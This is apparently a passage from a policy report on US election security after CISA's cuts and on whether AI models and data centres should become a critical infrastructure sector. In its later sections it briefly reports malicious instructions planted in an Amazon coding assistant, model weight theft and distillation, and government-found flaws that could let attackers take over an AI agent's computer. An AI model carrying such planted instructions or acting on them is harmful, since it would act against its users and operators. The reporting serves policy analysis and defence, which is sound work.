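Four months later the EI-ISAC had received none of the money. Senator Alex Padilla and Joe Morelle urged DHS to pay at once in a letter of 2 September, published by Padilla's office (2026), and asked for a reply within a week. In 2017, as California's secretary of state, Padilla had questioned whether the incoming Trump administration would respect the limits of the designation, but he was now asking the second Trump administration to provide the help that came with it.

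The $39.61 million in the letter was for the whole election programme, including staff, so the EI-ISAC could expect only a share of it. Congress put the instruction in the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act. Agencies normally follow such statements but aren't usually bound by them as they are by the text of an act. An earmark for the EI-ISAC in the act itself would have been harder to ignore.

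### Executive Order 14248

Trump did use the designation in Executive Order 14248, *Preserving and Protecting the Integrity of American Elections*, which he signed on 25 March 2025, three weeks after CISA told states it was defunding the EI-ISAC. Most of the order concerns proof of citizenship and deadlines for mail ballots. The designation appears in section 6, on voting systems.

In section 6(b), Trump ordered a DHS review of voting systems that rests only partly on the designation. He told the Homeland Security secretary to review the security of the electronic systems used to register voters and cast votes, and cited no legal authority for this. He then told the secretary, "as the head of the designated Sector Risk Management Agency", to assess the systems that connect to the internet. DHS has that role in elections only because Johnson designated election systems as critical infrastructure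 in 2017.

The review would probably have been possible without the designation. DHS was scanning election systems, with the states' agreement, months before the designation, and any president can ask a department for a report. Trump did not order states to open their systems to DHS, and the designation gives the department no power to force them to.

Section 6(a) depends on the designation more directly. In it, Trump told the attorney general and the Homeland Security secretary to prevent non-citizens from having any part in running federal elections, including handling ballots or equipment. The instruction applies "so long as" DHS maintains the designation, and only to the extent that the 2001 critical infrastructure statute and other laws permit. That statute grants almost no powers, but the order still relies on the designation for authority over election workers, even though Johnson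 had promised that the designation would bring no federal oversight.

This gave state officials who distrusted the administration a small reason to want the designation ended, since its practical benefits had mostly stopped and ending it would also end that instruction.

Officials kept looking for powers after the order. In the summer of 2025, ProPublica reported, a group of political appointees that had once called itself "Team America" began meeting at DHS headquarters to look for ways to carry it out. David Harvilicz, the assistant secretary who oversaw the security of election infrastructure, was a core member. His co-founder at an AI company had helped develop Trump's claims that hackers had tampered with voting in Michigan.

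### The request to hack a voting machine

A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine and hack it, and they wanted the findings for the White House. *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* (Mannix and Clark, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, bases this account on two former administration officials who knew of the request.

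Testing voting machines for flaws is normal security work, and CISA's usual practice was to tell the manufacturer about any flaws so that it could fix them. *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), Raw Story's republication of an investigation, reports that CISA's staff were alarmed by an instruction not to tell the manufacturer about any flaws they found. If only the White House knew about a flaw, the manufacturer couldn't fix it, but the administration could use it to cast doubt on an election result. One former official feared that the administration would "keep it in their back pocket" for that purpose.

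CISA's staff told the appointees several times that they could not carry out the request, and the appointees eventually gave up. One reason the staff could not do it was that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative, had just laid off the people with the skills. The cuts helped block the request, but an agency can't count on that kind of protection. The account depends on two unnamed people, but they describe the same request, terms and outcome, and the article is specific enough for DHS to rebut if it is wrong.

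The designation alone did not make this risk possible. CISA was a natural place to ask because it already worked on election security, but other agencies could do similar work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has no role in the election subsector comparable to CISA's, hired the company Mojave to examine voting machines from Puerto Rico. Defense One (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Trump adviser Kurt Olsen turned against Mojave and pushed to end its work when it found no evidence that anyone had hacked the machines. The intelligence office said the contract ended because Mojave had finished its analysis.

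### Help with conditions attached

In July 2026 DHS began to tie money and services to how states run elections. On 10 July it announced conditions on the Homeland Security Grant Program, which was offering more than $1 billion to state, tribal, territorial and local governments. The DHS (2026) announcement opened by calling election security part of protecting "the nation's critical infrastructure". States would have to do the following:

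- submit a plan to stop using voting systems that count votes from barcodes, and to use equipment that accepts hand-marked paper ballots
- check at least 5 percent of ballots by hand after each federal election
- compare the number of voters with the number of ballots
- run their voter rolls through SAVE, a DHS database for checking immigration status
- verify the citizenship of everyone who works at a polling place or operates election systems

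DHS would hold back 20 percent of each award until the state proved it had complied. The programme is worth just over $1 billion, so the total held back would exceed $200 million. According to guidance from FEMA, the DHS agency that runs the grants, the holdback also covers money for high-risk cities and for Operation Stonegarden, so a dispute over voter rolls could delay funds unrelated to elections.

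Security experts have long recommended some of these measures, especially paper ballots. But the department's legal authority to impose them came from its control of the grants, and it could have attached the same conditions if elections had never been designated critical infrastructure. The designation made the conditions sound more legitimate. The dispute over voter rolls is also about who is eligible to vote, which is a separate question from whether the systems work.

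A week later Markwayne Mullin, who had succeeded Noem, warned state officials that they could lose funding or face investigation if they did not comply with Trump's election demands. *Mullin pushes states to comply with election demands* (Swenson and Binkley, 2026) reports that experts thought the threats were probably hollow, because judges had stalled Trump's voting initiatives and the Constitution leaves states to run elections.

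In the same speech, Mullin promised a new election security plan from CISA within 30 days, then said that if states "participate in the SAVE program, we'll provide this service". Democracy Docket's *Trump admin will make states purge rolls or lose election security funding* (2026) interpreted this to mean that states would get CISA's help only if they used SAVE. It also reported that he had threatened state election chiefs with criminal charges. A court order already barred DHS from using SAVE to check most state voter rolls, so the department could not fully do what Mullin was asking of states.

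Norden told Democracy Docket that CISA's services had no value if state and local officials did not trust the agency. Some already distrusted it. In an NBC News report quoted by the House Democrats, one secretary of state said of the "political theater" at DHS, "I don't want that anywhere near my security operations". The old warning network had relied on states to report attacks on their own systems, which meant describing their weaknesses to the federal government. Some state authorities told ProPublica that they no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with CISA.

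### What states paid, and who went without

Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test his systems for vulnerabilities, a service CISA used to provide for free. If every state spent the same on this one service, the total would be $12.5 million, more than the $10 million CISA saved in March 2025. States differ in size and need, so the real total could be much higher or lower.

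Simon said Minnesota had replaced "almost all" of the lost services, but not the intelligence briefings, which he said a state cannot "go to a store and buy". Shenna Bellows, Maine's secretary of state, also wanted the briefings back, though she said the cuts had broken trust with federal officials.

States also lost a way to talk to each other on Election Day. In 2024 the EI-ISAC ran an online situation room on a DHS platform, and Maine's cybersecurity director learned there about harmful websites in time to block them. The EI-ISAC lost the platform when it lost its federal agreement. During the November 2025 elections it sent members a written update every two hours instead, so counties could no longer tell each other in real time what they were seeing. The federal government still passed its own threat information to the Center for Internet Security, according to Gilligan.

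Small offices probably lost the most. By December 2025, about half the states and 3,000 local organisations, including 500 election offices, had bought some form of paid membership. Those 500 offices are about 5 percent of local election jurisdictions, compared with at least 22 percent in the free EI-ISAC in 2020. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because a statewide membership can cover local offices that did not sign up themselves, and the centre was still serving some offices that had not paid. Paul Lux, who runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, said that an extra $1,000 for membership would be "nearly impossible" for some offices.

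By the summer of 2026 the paid network had members in 44 states, and *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* described it as a patchwork. Some states paid for all their local offices, and in others each office had to buy its own membership. Former CISA specialists had also joined nonprofits and technology companies that offered free help. But about two dozen states had banned private funding for elections after Mark Zuckerberg's foundation gave money to election offices in 2020, and in at least some of them the ban also covers free services. States had passed these laws when federal help was still free, to keep private influence out of elections.

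Other officials, mostly Republicans, thought the loss was manageable. Paul Pate, Iowa's secretary of state, said his office had learned from CISA how to run tabletop exercises and teach others to run them. Kris Warner in West Virginia said some help had continued, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. He had also hired a departing CISA election adviser. Denny Hoskins in Missouri had the "utmost confidence" in Trump's administration to deal with attacks, though he said hackers tried to get into the state's files every day.

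Party loyalty may explain part of the difference, but Pate also said that cybersecurity costs for election offices had "gone crazy", and Brad Raffensperger in Georgia missed the briefings. West Virginia's experience also fits a wider pattern in which CISA still helps state governments in general. Officials in a handful of states got security assessments, sometimes by not mentioning that the system was for elections. Election offices could therefore get some help more easily as ordinary state agencies than as critical infrastructure.

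Some of the gains from the earlier years outlasted the funding. States still had paper ballots, staff who had been through CISA's exercises, and working relationships with their counterparts elsewhere. A person who works with election officials told CNN that they were "happy it's now and not a few years ago".

### The plan 40 days before the vote

By July 2026 CISA was trying to rebuild. It was reassigning some of its remaining staff as liaisons to "build trusted relationships" with state and local officials, according to a memo that Sneed and colleagues obtained. That month a CISA official told congressional staff that the agency had lost too many people to provide its normal help before the midterms.

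CISA published its Election Infrastructure Security Plan on 24 September, more than a month after Mullin's deadline. Early voting had already begun in a few states, and election offices would normally have done most of their preparation by then. Geoff Hale, who worked on election security at CISA until the cuts, thought the damage had already been done because foreign attackers begin long before Election Day. He estimated the information gap at "14 to 18 months".

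The 13-page plan is sensible as general guidance. CISA recommended paper ballots, stronger logins for voter registration databases, and two-person teams from different parties to handle ballots. It also listed free, voluntary services, including scans, break-in tests and exercises. *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Coker, 2026) mentions no requirement to use SAVE in return, so Mullin's condition seems to have been left out of the plan. The plan also left out the EI-ISAC.

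The plan is less useful on that year's threats. CISA named no specific 2026 threat from Russia, Iran or China, although the United States was at war with Iran, which had targeted voter data in 2020. CISA also wrote that DHS had "consistently supported" its services to election officials, but several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that live exercises and penetration tests had not been available to them, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late* (2026). Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, said of the plan's timing, "yeah, nice effort".

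Some offices accepted the late help anyway. Arizona planned to use federal support on Election Day, even though its secretary of state had been relying on what he called a "ragtag team" of former federal and state specialists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*).

### The 2026 midterms as a test

Two days before the vote, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. According to an excerpt in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), intelligence officials were tracking familiar influence efforts by Russia, China and Iran, but the cuts had made it harder to pass on what they knew.

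Election Day, 3 November, was fairly quiet. A bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio. Equipment problems in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). One state election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services and five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator. By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*).

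This is encouraging, but one calm election day is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. States had spent their own money to fill the gaps, so the vote tested a partly rebuilt system. It did not show how the smallest offices, which could not afford replacements, would have coped with a serious attack.

The lack of reports is also weaker evidence than it would have been in 2024. In that election CISA ran a war room, exchanged information with state and local officials, and briefed reporters every few hours. In 2026 fewer offices were in direct contact with a national centre, and some states were reluctant to tell CISA anything. When fewer members of a network send in reports, fewer attacks will come to light, even if just as many occur.

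Serious intrusions can also take a long time to discover, as they did in the states Russia targeted in 2016. A month after the midterms, no official after-action review had become public. A useful review would have election offices search their logs from before the election, as DHS asked them to in 2016, and would compare states that bought coverage for every county with states that left counties to buy their own.

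## What would an AI designation cover, and does AI meet the test?

In August 2026, a month after CISA began trying to rebuild its election work, an advocacy group asked the president to add AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The case is strong in parts, but some of those parts apply to data centres and others to AI models. Recent failures and attacks have shown that losing a large data centre can do serious damage, but data centres already belong to existing sectors. AI models face threats that no existing sector was set up to handle, but there is much less evidence that losing one would badly hurt the country.

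### The proposals

The widest proposal is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which the nonprofit published on 20 August 2026. Its authors, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, want the president to create an AI sector by national security memorandum, which would also bring AI companies under CIRCIA's reporting rules. The sector would have four parts:

- AI models, including their weights and the software for building and testing them
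- data centres and other computing facilities that run AI
- the design and manufacture of AI chips
- the platforms that deliver AI to customers

The designation would also cover outside infrastructure built for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre's site. Maksimov said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA made the most sense as lead agency because it already coordinates across departments.

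Three years earlier, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had suggested a more modest version. It wrote in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that frontier AI could become "a special sub-sector of the existing IT sector", to help AI labs and federal agencies share information about well-resourced hackers. Anthropic offered this only as an example, but it is the form Johnson chose for elections.

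Other proposals leave out the models. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. At a House hearing on 29 April 2026, Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggested a sector that combines data centres with cloud providers, because the same companies own many of both. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry group, saw a benefit in data centres having their own coordinating council, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

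Some members of Congress have proposed measures that don't depend on a designation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, some of whose Virginia constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, introduced a bill in May 2026 to create a strategy for protecting data centres and their neighbours (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026)). Senator Mark Warner's bills of July 2026 would regulate frontier models and data centres directly.

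The most general objection predates the 2026 proposals. *Critical Risks*, written in early 2024 by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that critical infrastructure had become too broad a category to build AI rules on. The category covers casinos, perfume makers and shopping centres, and by CISA's figures three of its 16 sectors account for more than half of the US economy. Mercatus thought this breadth made sense for sharing information, the system's original purpose, but not for regulation. It preferred a short list of the systems the country cannot do without. The paper was criticising rules for AI used inside power grids and hospitals, but its argument is also relevant to the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan, which would attach reporting duties and security standards to a newly defined sector.

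### The model, the company and the compute

These proposals mix three things that have different owners and need different protection.

| | Who owns it | Where it is | What protecting it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, though anyone can copy a model with public weights | On servers in many data centres | Preventing theft and tampering, and keeping it running |
| Company | Its shareholders | Offices and networks, mostly in the US for the leading American developers | Vetting staff, securing internal systems, warning of threats |
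| Compute | Largely cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Data centres in the US and abroad, and chip factories concentrated in East Asia | Guards, electricity, cooling and spare capacity |

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the developer with a working copy, so the harm comes from what the thief can now do with the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 RAND study that identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the security newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the defences of frontier AI companies at about the third level of RAND's scale, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not governments. This is a single newsletter's estimate, but it fits Anthropic's view in 2023 that labs needed security far above normal commercial practice. Models with public weights can't be stolen in this way, because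 anyone may download them, and an attack on one company can't take every copy offline.

The company matters separately because attackers often get in through people and office systems. According to the same newsletter, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, and in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. The company also matters because coordinating councils and ISACs have organisations as members, so designating "models" would in practice enrol the firms that make them.

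Some of the weakest points in AI compute infrastructure are outside the data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the substations and large transformers that power them, which are lightly guarded, and a replacement transformer can take months or years to arrive. American Security Project adds the small water utilities that many data centres rely on for cooling, which often have minimal IT staff. Substations and water utilities already belong to designated sectors, so designating data centres would not add protection for either.

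American Security Project also estimates that closing the gaps by 2030 would cost at least $500 billion for computing capacity and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences, on top of current plans. Designation would mostly affect the smaller sum. The larger one would pay for enough spare capacity to move work elsewhere when a site fails, and building that capacity depends on investors, permits and electricity. The think tank reports that about 60 percent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

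### Where the test comes from

In a 2021 defence act, Congress told DHS to review the list of sectors at least every five years. CISA did the first review, dated 12 November 2021 and published as Department of Homeland Security (2023). It included a procedure for deciding whether something should become a sector. No such procedure existed when Johnson designated elections. The second review is due at about the end of 2026 and is an obvious occasion to consider AI. If DHS recommends a change, the president has 180 days to act on it and must explain the decision to Congress, according to the statute on FindLaw.

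The procedure has five questions:

1. Is the proposed sector a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
4. Does it face risks that existing rules and bodies do not fully address?
5. Do its main players need to keep up a partnership beyond the ones they already have?

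Americans for Responsible Innovation merges the first two criteria, which gives the four-part version that appears in the AI debate. It also softens the last one by asking whether a sector would "meaningfully benefit" from coordination, which almost any industry would. CISA asks whether the participants need something beyond what exists.

CISA recommends designation only if every answer is yes. But it describes the process as a deliberation with agencies and industry, "not a fixed algorithm", and sets no threshold for "debilitating". Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different answers on AI.

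### Is AI one sector?

Frontier models pass this part of the test fairly easily. A few companies do the same kind of work, and their models provide a recognisable function to many customers. The lower cutoff for coverage is unsettled, since thousands of smaller firms adapt existing models.

Compute is a clear collection of assets, but it is hard to call it an *AI* sector because cloud companies run banking, shopping and AI from the same networks and often the same sites. One of Warner's tax proposals would treat a facility as an AI data centre if at least 20 percent of it is used for AI, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the proposal does not define how to calculate that share. Montgomery's combination of data centres and cloud providers avoids this problem by dropping AI from the definition.

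Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a full sector that runs from chip factories to customer apps. Its parts depend on each other, but a chip manufacturer and an app platform have little in common in how they could fail or who could help them.

### What happens when it stops working

The best evidence that losing compute can be debilitating is an accidental outage in October 2025, when a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses disrupted one region of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Montgomery (2026) testified in writing that the outage affected Venmo, Delta Air Lines, AT&T, Signal and several global banks, and that it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. He also testified that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 percent of the cloud market, so a failure at one of them has wide effects.

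Iran then provided evidence of intent when its drones hit three Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out what part the sites played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Montgomery, one strike caused little disruption, but another left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services.

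Both cases support designating compute, but they offer little support for designating AI. The services that failed were payments, taxis and airline systems, which would have failed in the same way without language models. The strikes also happened abroad. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned American data centres in other countries, and a domestic designation would not obviously create one.

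Known attacks in the United States are smaller. The American Security Project reports that anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment at data centres. It also warns that companies rarely report physical intrusions, because no general rule requires them to, so the known cases are probably an undercount.

For models, the evidence is mostly about use. In a 2024 survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The Pentagon has made Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system a permanent programme. Adoption has grown since the survey. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warned in December that AI was becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than operators could guard against the risks.

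But using a tool every day does not mean losing it would be debilitating. A government analyst whose chatbot goes down may write the memo more slowly or switch to a rival product. An outage would be much worse for a system that makes decisions without a person and has no fallback. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where a system's output is the main basis for important decisions. Neither group reports how many of these could continue for a week without their model.

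The more worrying scenario is a model that keeps running after someone has tampered with it. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an official Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. Because a few developers supply models to so many customers, one compromised model could spread the same fault widely. A tampered model has arguably lost its capacity to function, so this scenario could meet the legal definition. It is also the best argument for including models, though the evidence for it so far is a near miss.

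Theft and distillation may be the most serious threats to the developers, but they fit the legal definition badly because they neither incapacitate nor destroy the developers' models. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House described distillation campaigns against American models as "industrial-scale".

### Is there a gap in the existing rules?

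Supporters of a data centre sector say that responsibility for data centres is unclear. The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, said at the April hearing that the current system "does not clearly answer" which agency is responsible. The American Security Project says that AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies.

Data centres already have some coverage under existing sectors. Montgomery testified that they fall partly under information technology and partly under communications, and CISA leads both. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology ISAC, told the subcommittee that his organisation had a special interest group for data centre providers.

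The main problem is that existing sectors get poor support. CISA's newest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, and Montgomery says a GAO recommendation that the agency assess whether its support for that sector is effective has been open since 2021. By CISA's own assessment, 40 percent of posts in key mission areas were vacant. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), some sector plans have not been updated in more than a decade. A separate data centre sector would get its own plan and council, but the same understaffed agency would have to write the plan and run the council's meetings. ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes a critic who said Washington keeps naming things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them.

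The case that existing sectors leave a gap is stronger for models. No sector plan was written to address weight theft or poisoned training data. The government does have some arrangements, including voluntary testing before release, and the April memorandum told agencies to share information about distillation with companies. But no agency has the standing job of helping AI developers protect their models, as CISA did for election offices. An information technology subsector of the kind Anthropic suggested would fill that gap with much less disruption than a new sector.

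### Would coordination add anything?

CISA's last question is probably the hardest to answer with a yes for data centres. They have an ISAC group, the councils of two sectors and a single lead agency. The partnerships they lack are mostly ones that DHS let lapse. For example, a joint government-industry task force on supply chains for both sectors expired in January 2026.

The answer is less clear for models. The leading AI developers, unlike the thousands of local election offices, are few enough to contact each other directly. But they can't get federal intelligence that way, so the most plausible benefit of designation is easier access to threat briefings and security clearances, if the government has the staff to provide it.

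### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

In its 2021 review, CISA also recommended evaluating space and the bioeconomy as possible new sectors. The Federal Senior Leadership Council, which brings together the agencies that lead the existing sectors, evaluated them over about a year. In NSM-22, President Biden kept the same 16 sectors.

In the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), officials explained why neither space nor the bioeconomy became its own sector. They said space was "really a part of so many different sectors" that separating it did not make sense "at this time", and that council members did not think the bioeconomy needed its own sector. They said they could revisit both decisions before the next five-year review. CyberScoop reported that cloud computing, which some experts had also wanted as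 a sector, stayed under the information technology council.

The procedure may have favoured refusing to designate space. In The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, critics blamed the council's need for consensus. Its members were the agencies that might have had to give up some of their authority. Political leaders had also indicated the answer early. Asked whether space would become the 17th sector, Chris Inglis, then the national cyber director, said "I don't think so", according to README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin*.

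Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI differs from space because space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, while AI has none equal to its risks. The group also argues that AI's risks are distinctive enough to need a new sector, unlike the bioeconomy's.

Officials refused to make space a sector because it runs through many others. The first claim does not address that objection, which also applies to AI. Much of the group's own report describes AI at work in finance, energy, defence and government, and Maksimov argued for CISA as lead agency on the ground that AI will be "so prevalent" across infrastructure. A better reply is that the objection was weak. Every sector uses electricity, yet energy has been a sector for decades, because the companies that produce it form a recognisable group. Frontier model developers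 do too. Anyone who accepts this reply for AI should probably accept it for satellite operators as well.

The claim about distinctive risks holds for models, because poisoning and weight theft have no close equivalent elsewhere, but not for compute. Power cuts, drones, faulty settings and insiders threaten telephone exchanges and refineries as well as data centres, so the council could give data centres the same answer it gave on the bioeconomy.

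### Who would lead

Even if AI met every part of the test, agencies would still have to agree on who takes charge. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop he expected a turf war. He had been through the attempt to create a space sector and called it "as complicated as trying to find an owner". The Commerce and Treasury departments have both taken larger roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

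Under CISA's criteria, the lead agency should have technical expertise, the sector's trust and enough resources. CISA has long experience of running sectors but is short of staff. Commerce has CAISI, which tests frontier models and probably knows more about them than CISA does, but it has not had to run threat warnings for an industry. CISA may therefore be the natural lead for data centres and Commerce for models, and a single AI sector would force a choice between them.

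Hayden still expects frontier models to be covered one day, perhaps through the information technology sector. He pointed out that ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for CIPAC, lets the CISA director add individual companies to existing sectors. If that power works as he describes, CISA could add OpenAI or Anthropic without a presidential memorandum or a dispute over creating a 17th sector.

Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, also expects a designation for such companies and for data centre operators. But he has doubts about the system they would join, and told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". CSC 2.0 (2023), a think tank that continues the work of a congressional cyber commission, supports his view. It judged the lead agencies' performance "inconsistent at best and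 wholly deficient at worst", and that was two years before the cuts at CISA.

### Data centres abroad

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised operators a dedicated team of officials, priority access to its cyber security agency and better coordination with the emergency services in a crisis. Like the American designation of election systems, it offered help and imposed no security rules.

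The rules needed a separate law, and in November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would require larger data centres to manage their security risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Australia and the European Union legislated directly. Australian law has listed data storage and processing as a critical infrastructure sector since 2021, and the EU's 2022 cyber security directive, NIS2, imposes binding duties on data centre operators.

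All three defined their measures in terms of data centres or data processing, regardless of what the computers are used for, and none of the measures singles out frontier models. This avoids having to decide which buildings count as AI, but it lets the owners of model weights decide how to secure them.

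## Would threat sharing and coordination work among AI companies?

Threat sharing could work among frontier AI companies, though it would look little like the system election offices had. Free federal services would matter much less to the companies, because they can pay for their own security and often see attacks before the government does. They would still want federal intelligence on foreign attackers, and the government needs to know what they see. Several channels for sharing this information existed or were planned by late 2026, but the law that protects companies when they share threat information was due to expire on 11 December. Data centre operators have more in common with election offices than frontier AI companies do.

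### A handful of rivals

The 10,300 local election offices are too many to warn each other directly, so only a central body like the EI-ISAC could pass warnings between them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had six members in 2025, after Amazon and Meta joined. With only six companies, the heads of security can phone each other.

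The small number of AI companies also makes it harder to share threats anonymously. A warning centre with thousands of members can leave out the victim's name and nobody will guess it, but in a group of six the others will often work it out. Counties don't compete for voters, so they have little reason to hide an attack from their neighbours. If an AI company admits that someone nearly stole its model weights, its rivals could use that to win over its customers.

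Rivals in other industries share threat information. Banks have had an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) since 1999, and the Cyber Threat Alliance, which exchanges data on attacks, consists mostly of competing security companies.

A network with few contributors can also lose most of its information when one of them leaves. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) examined a free federal system, launched in 2016, through which companies and agencies automatically exchange technical signs of attacks. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of these signs stopped taking part, and the total fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. The total was back above 10 million by 2024, mainly because one private cybersecurity platform had joined and was supplying 89 percent of the public feed. By then, the number of nonfederal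 participants had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87.

The auditors blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit members. The participants they interviewed found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 the auditors approached gave feedback.

### Free services, intelligence and clearances

CyberScoop described an AI designation as a way to give the industry access to federal services, tools and resources. Free testing helped persuade the states, but Minnesota expected to pay about $250,000 to replace it, which would be a trivial sum for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

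There are also early efforts to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that ran the EI-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments use AI to defend their networks. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump also told federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

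An AI company could not easily replace federal intelligence. It can monitor its own network, but it cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications or question an arrested hacker. Several secretaries of state missed the federal briefings more than the technical help, although some election officials were disappointed by briefings that contained little more than news reports. AI companies facing the same foreign governments would probably value briefings too, if they contained more than that.

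An AI company should find it easier to act on a briefing than election officials did, because it can request security clearances for the people who run its own network. In principle, it can get them without a critical infrastructure designation, since CISA had 1,991 active clearances for private-sector staff in 2024 and granted 396 that year, according to DHS OIG.

Companies also hold much of the information that the government lacks. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes an AI-driven attack in which humans acted only as strategic supervisors. Anthropic detected the attack through its own monitoring, and people outside the company could not easily have seen the attackers' instructions to the model. The government can learn about such attacks early only if companies choose to report them, and it needs enough skilled staff to use the reports.

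The government sometimes finds a problem that a company has missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. Used together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

### What the companies would share

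Of the threats AI companies face, attempts to steal model weights are closest to what the EI-ISAC handled. Attackers who fail at one company may try the next with the same tools, so a list of their network addresses and methods is useful if it arrives quickly. Knowing how attackers got in can be as useful as knowing their addresses. After an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, any other AI company using that contractor would have wanted to know the same day.

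Distillation campaigns are harder to spot, because each request looks like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could match. Comparing many accounts reveals the campaign. If a rival spread its accounts across several American companies, each company would see only part of the pattern, which gives them a good reason to share what they find.

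On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). The six included DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic had named more than six months earlier. Here a company was ahead of the agencies, at least in public, whereas in 2016 federal agencies knew that Russia was behind the scanning and the states did not. The advisory still helped by putting the government's authority behind the charge and warning developers that had not caught anyone themselves.

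Distillation is common in the industry and is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), one US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American companies benefit commercially from the first view, so joint work against distillation protects their market position as well as the country's security.

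AI companies could safely share some information about insider threats, such as how a spy got through hiring checks. But naming a suspected employee to competitors could ruin an innocent person's career and lead to a lawsuit, so companies would do better to take names to the FBI.

Vulnerabilities that models find are different because most are flaws in other people's software. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that some models let attackers do in "weeks and days" what used to take months or years. He said utilities and the government must be able to fix flaws just as fast. The FBI's 2016 list of hostile addresses took eight days to reach counties in one state, which would be far too slow for warnings about these flaws.

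### The channels in late 2026

| Channel | What it is for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Exchanges between AI companies about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Companies signed it by March 2025 |
| CAISI agreements | Government testing of models, with results going back to the developer | First signed in August 2024, voluntary |
| AI-ISAC | Warnings about AI security for critical infrastructure | Proposed in July 2025, no known launch |
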